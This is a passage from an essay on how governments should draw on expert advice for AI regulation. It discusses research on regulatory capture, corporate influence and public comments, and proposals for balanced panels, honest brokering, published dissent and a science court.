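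The field may also be less closed than its critics think. *What holds AI safety together?*, an online analysis of joint authorship in 200 papers, found that 95.6% of the institutions in its network were connected, directly or through others. Elite universities were the most central. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three most prolific institutions but were much less central, because they collaborated less with outsiders. So safety research is not simply centered on the companies. But co-authors can still share assumptions, and a network centered on elite universities is narrow in a different way from one centered on companies.

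The most practical reply is that governments have few other people to ask. Critics of company influence often have industry connections themselves. In an interview study of corporate influence, one AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of colleagues at a conference on fairness in AI, all very critical of corporate power, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had. This is only an anecdote, but universities do depend on companies for computing power and funding.

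The scarcity of people with experience of the most advanced models justifies hiring from the safety community, but not hiring only from it. Many jobs in a testing body do not require that experience. A statistician from medical research can check whether a trial is large enough, and a labour lawyer can notice that a test ignores how employers will use a system. A government could hire such people even if every available expert on dangerous capabilities came from the same few companies and nonprofits.

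### Regulatory capture

Those who prefer AI safety researchers to industry advisers often cite the danger of regulatory capture. Officials need information about AI, but companies hold most of it, and their interests differ from the public's. Officials who rely on that information may therefore adopt policies that serve the companies.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture narrowly, as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and was caused by industry influence. By this definition, a good rule that a company persuaded an official to adopt is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials thought of on their own. The presence of a former company employee in government is not enough to establish capture.

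Kevin Wei carried out 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics or other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups, four of them European. None of the interviewees was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two co-authors independently classified the answers.

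Fifteen of the interviews covered agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about, for example by presenting every rule as helping China. Thirteen covered advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, ten covered industry influence on academia, and nine covered companies' control over information about their own models. The status of technology executives and experts and influence over the media came up in seven interviews each.

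Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy had already been captured. A majority feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which is what many commentators mean by capture.

The counts show which channels these experts considered important, but not how often each one changed a policy. The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues found interviewees partly through their own contacts. Showing interviewees a prepared table may also have prompted some answers. Capture is hard to establish in any study of this kind, because the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. People who put innovation first may see a light rule as a success that others, who put preventing harm first, see as capture. This disagreement is also a problem for Thomas Christiano's division of labour,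 since experts can hardly take their aims from citizens who have not chosen between these goals.

Interviewees disagreed about how serious the "revolving door" between companies and government was. One executive at an advocacy group compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts had no industry ties and would not seek an industry job later. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, which they know far better than officials do. In-house experts could help officials win those arguments. But the staffer also said that extra expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to adopt "the most extreme" forms of regulation. Depending on the regulation, experts could be preventing mistakes or making officials too timid.

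Wei and colleagues studied only corporate influence and acknowledged that other interests can influence policy in different ways. The research was paid for by gifts from supporters of RAND, which itself supplies AI advice. Nothing suggests that this affected the findings, but a similar study of philanthropic influence would be useful.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed. Their *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes AI companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law. They searched news coverage of major international AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are good evidence that companies use a tactic, but weaker evidence that it changed a law.

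Evidence from formal consultations is less worrying. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material.

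This finding does not rule out capture by companies, which may prefer other channels, such as the private meetings that Wei's interviewees described. It does show that other groups also rely on their own work. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55% of commenters' citations to their own material, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. A government that replaced company advisers with think tank staff would still have to check whether the new advisers were mostly citing themselves.

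### Balanced membership

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how science and politics affect each other, examined the committees that advise American health and environmental regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She found that committee members negotiated with one another and with the agencies over what counted as good enough science, as well as passing on settled facts. If facts emerge partly from negotiation, it matters who takes part, which is a strong argument for balanced membership.

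The most direct answer to the objection that experts come from a narrow pool is to balance the panel, but someone has to decide what to balance. Members drawn equally from companies, universities and nonprofits might still all depend on the same donor or ignore the same harms. Jasanoff's later essay *Technologies of Humility* (2003) suggests better questions: who framed the problem, who is most vulnerable, and who will gain or lose? A panel on hiring software that could not answer these questions would need different members, even if the existing ones were distinguished.

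Appointing equal numbers of experts from opposing sides would be a mistake where the evidence strongly favours one side. A panel can also include several schools of thought, but a single official, such as a director of testing, cannot personally represent them all, so the government would have to seek balance among the director's deputies and outside reviewers.

### Options instead of one recommendation

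Roger Pielke, a political scientist, distinguishes four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings without regard to policy, and a science arbiter answers factual questions that officials ask. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out a range of policies and what each would involve, so that officials can choose according to their own values.

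Pielke mainly criticises experts who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He does not object to open advocacy. Presenting options therefore answers Douglas's worry about hidden values, and it fits Thomas Christiano's division of labour. Anna and Ben's adviser could describe an immediate release, a release to selected customers and a three-month delay, with a range of risks and costs for each. The two officials could then reach different decisions from the same report.

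The adviser still decides which options to include. If she leaves out a permanent ban because she thinks it absurd, she has made a political judgement. Pielke suggests that a group with varied views usually presents options better than one person, so this approach works best when the advisory body has a balanced membership.

Honest brokers are also hard to recognise from the outside. Tran and colleagues apply Pielke's label to civil society groups because the groups' comments drew on several kinds of source. But their study did not record which policies the comments supported, and an advocate can cite many kinds of source in favour of a single policy. A better test would be whether a comment fairly describes an option that its author opposes.

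### Published dissent

Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist, argues in *Politics and Expertise* (2021) that scientific advisers should reveal their disagreements to the public instead of presenting a consensus. Disclosing disagreement is the best answer to Turner's problem of dependence. An official who reads only a unanimous report can't tell which conclusions were close calls. If two advisers explain why they would have put the risk at 2% instead of 0.5%, she knows what to ask about, even if she couldn't have found the weakness herself.

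Opponents of regulation can exploit dissent, as tobacco companies did when they exaggerated doubts about the harm from smoking. A panel can make this harder by publishing how many members disagreed, on which point and why, so that one dissenter out of twenty does not look like an even split. Publishing dissent cannot make up for recruiting everyone from one community, because it is useful only if some members disagree.

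### Public scrutiny

Pamuk also proposes a science court, adapting an idea that the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz put forward in the 1960s. Experts would argue opposing sides of a disputed question and cross-examine each other. Kantrowitz wanted scientists to judge the result, but Pamuk would give that role to ordinary citizens. Experts would still influence what evidence is heard, but citizens would decide how much weight to give it. The proposal addresses Estlund's objection because knowledge would no longer bring power, and Turner's because cross-examination would expose weak points that a lay audience might miss.

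Such a court would be too slow to judge every new model, but it would be better suited to recurring questions, such as how much weight to give a small chance of mass casualties. A jury could debate whether Anna's ratio of 1,000 or Ben's 100 was more reasonable, and elected leaders could then set a threshold for testers to use. Some evidence about weapons would have to stay secret, but a jury can discuss how much risk is acceptable without learning how to make a pathogen.

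American agencies already use a cheaper form of scrutiny, public comments. Of the 13,698 comments Tran and colleagues started with, they excluded 10,452 that were under two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. Long comments full of evidence come mostly from organisations, so consultation alone does little to help ordinary citizens question an expert. Agencies may also acknowledge a comment without acting on it. Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency could make consultation more useful by asking people about the value judgements in a draft, such as how much risk is acceptable, and then explaining what it changed in response.
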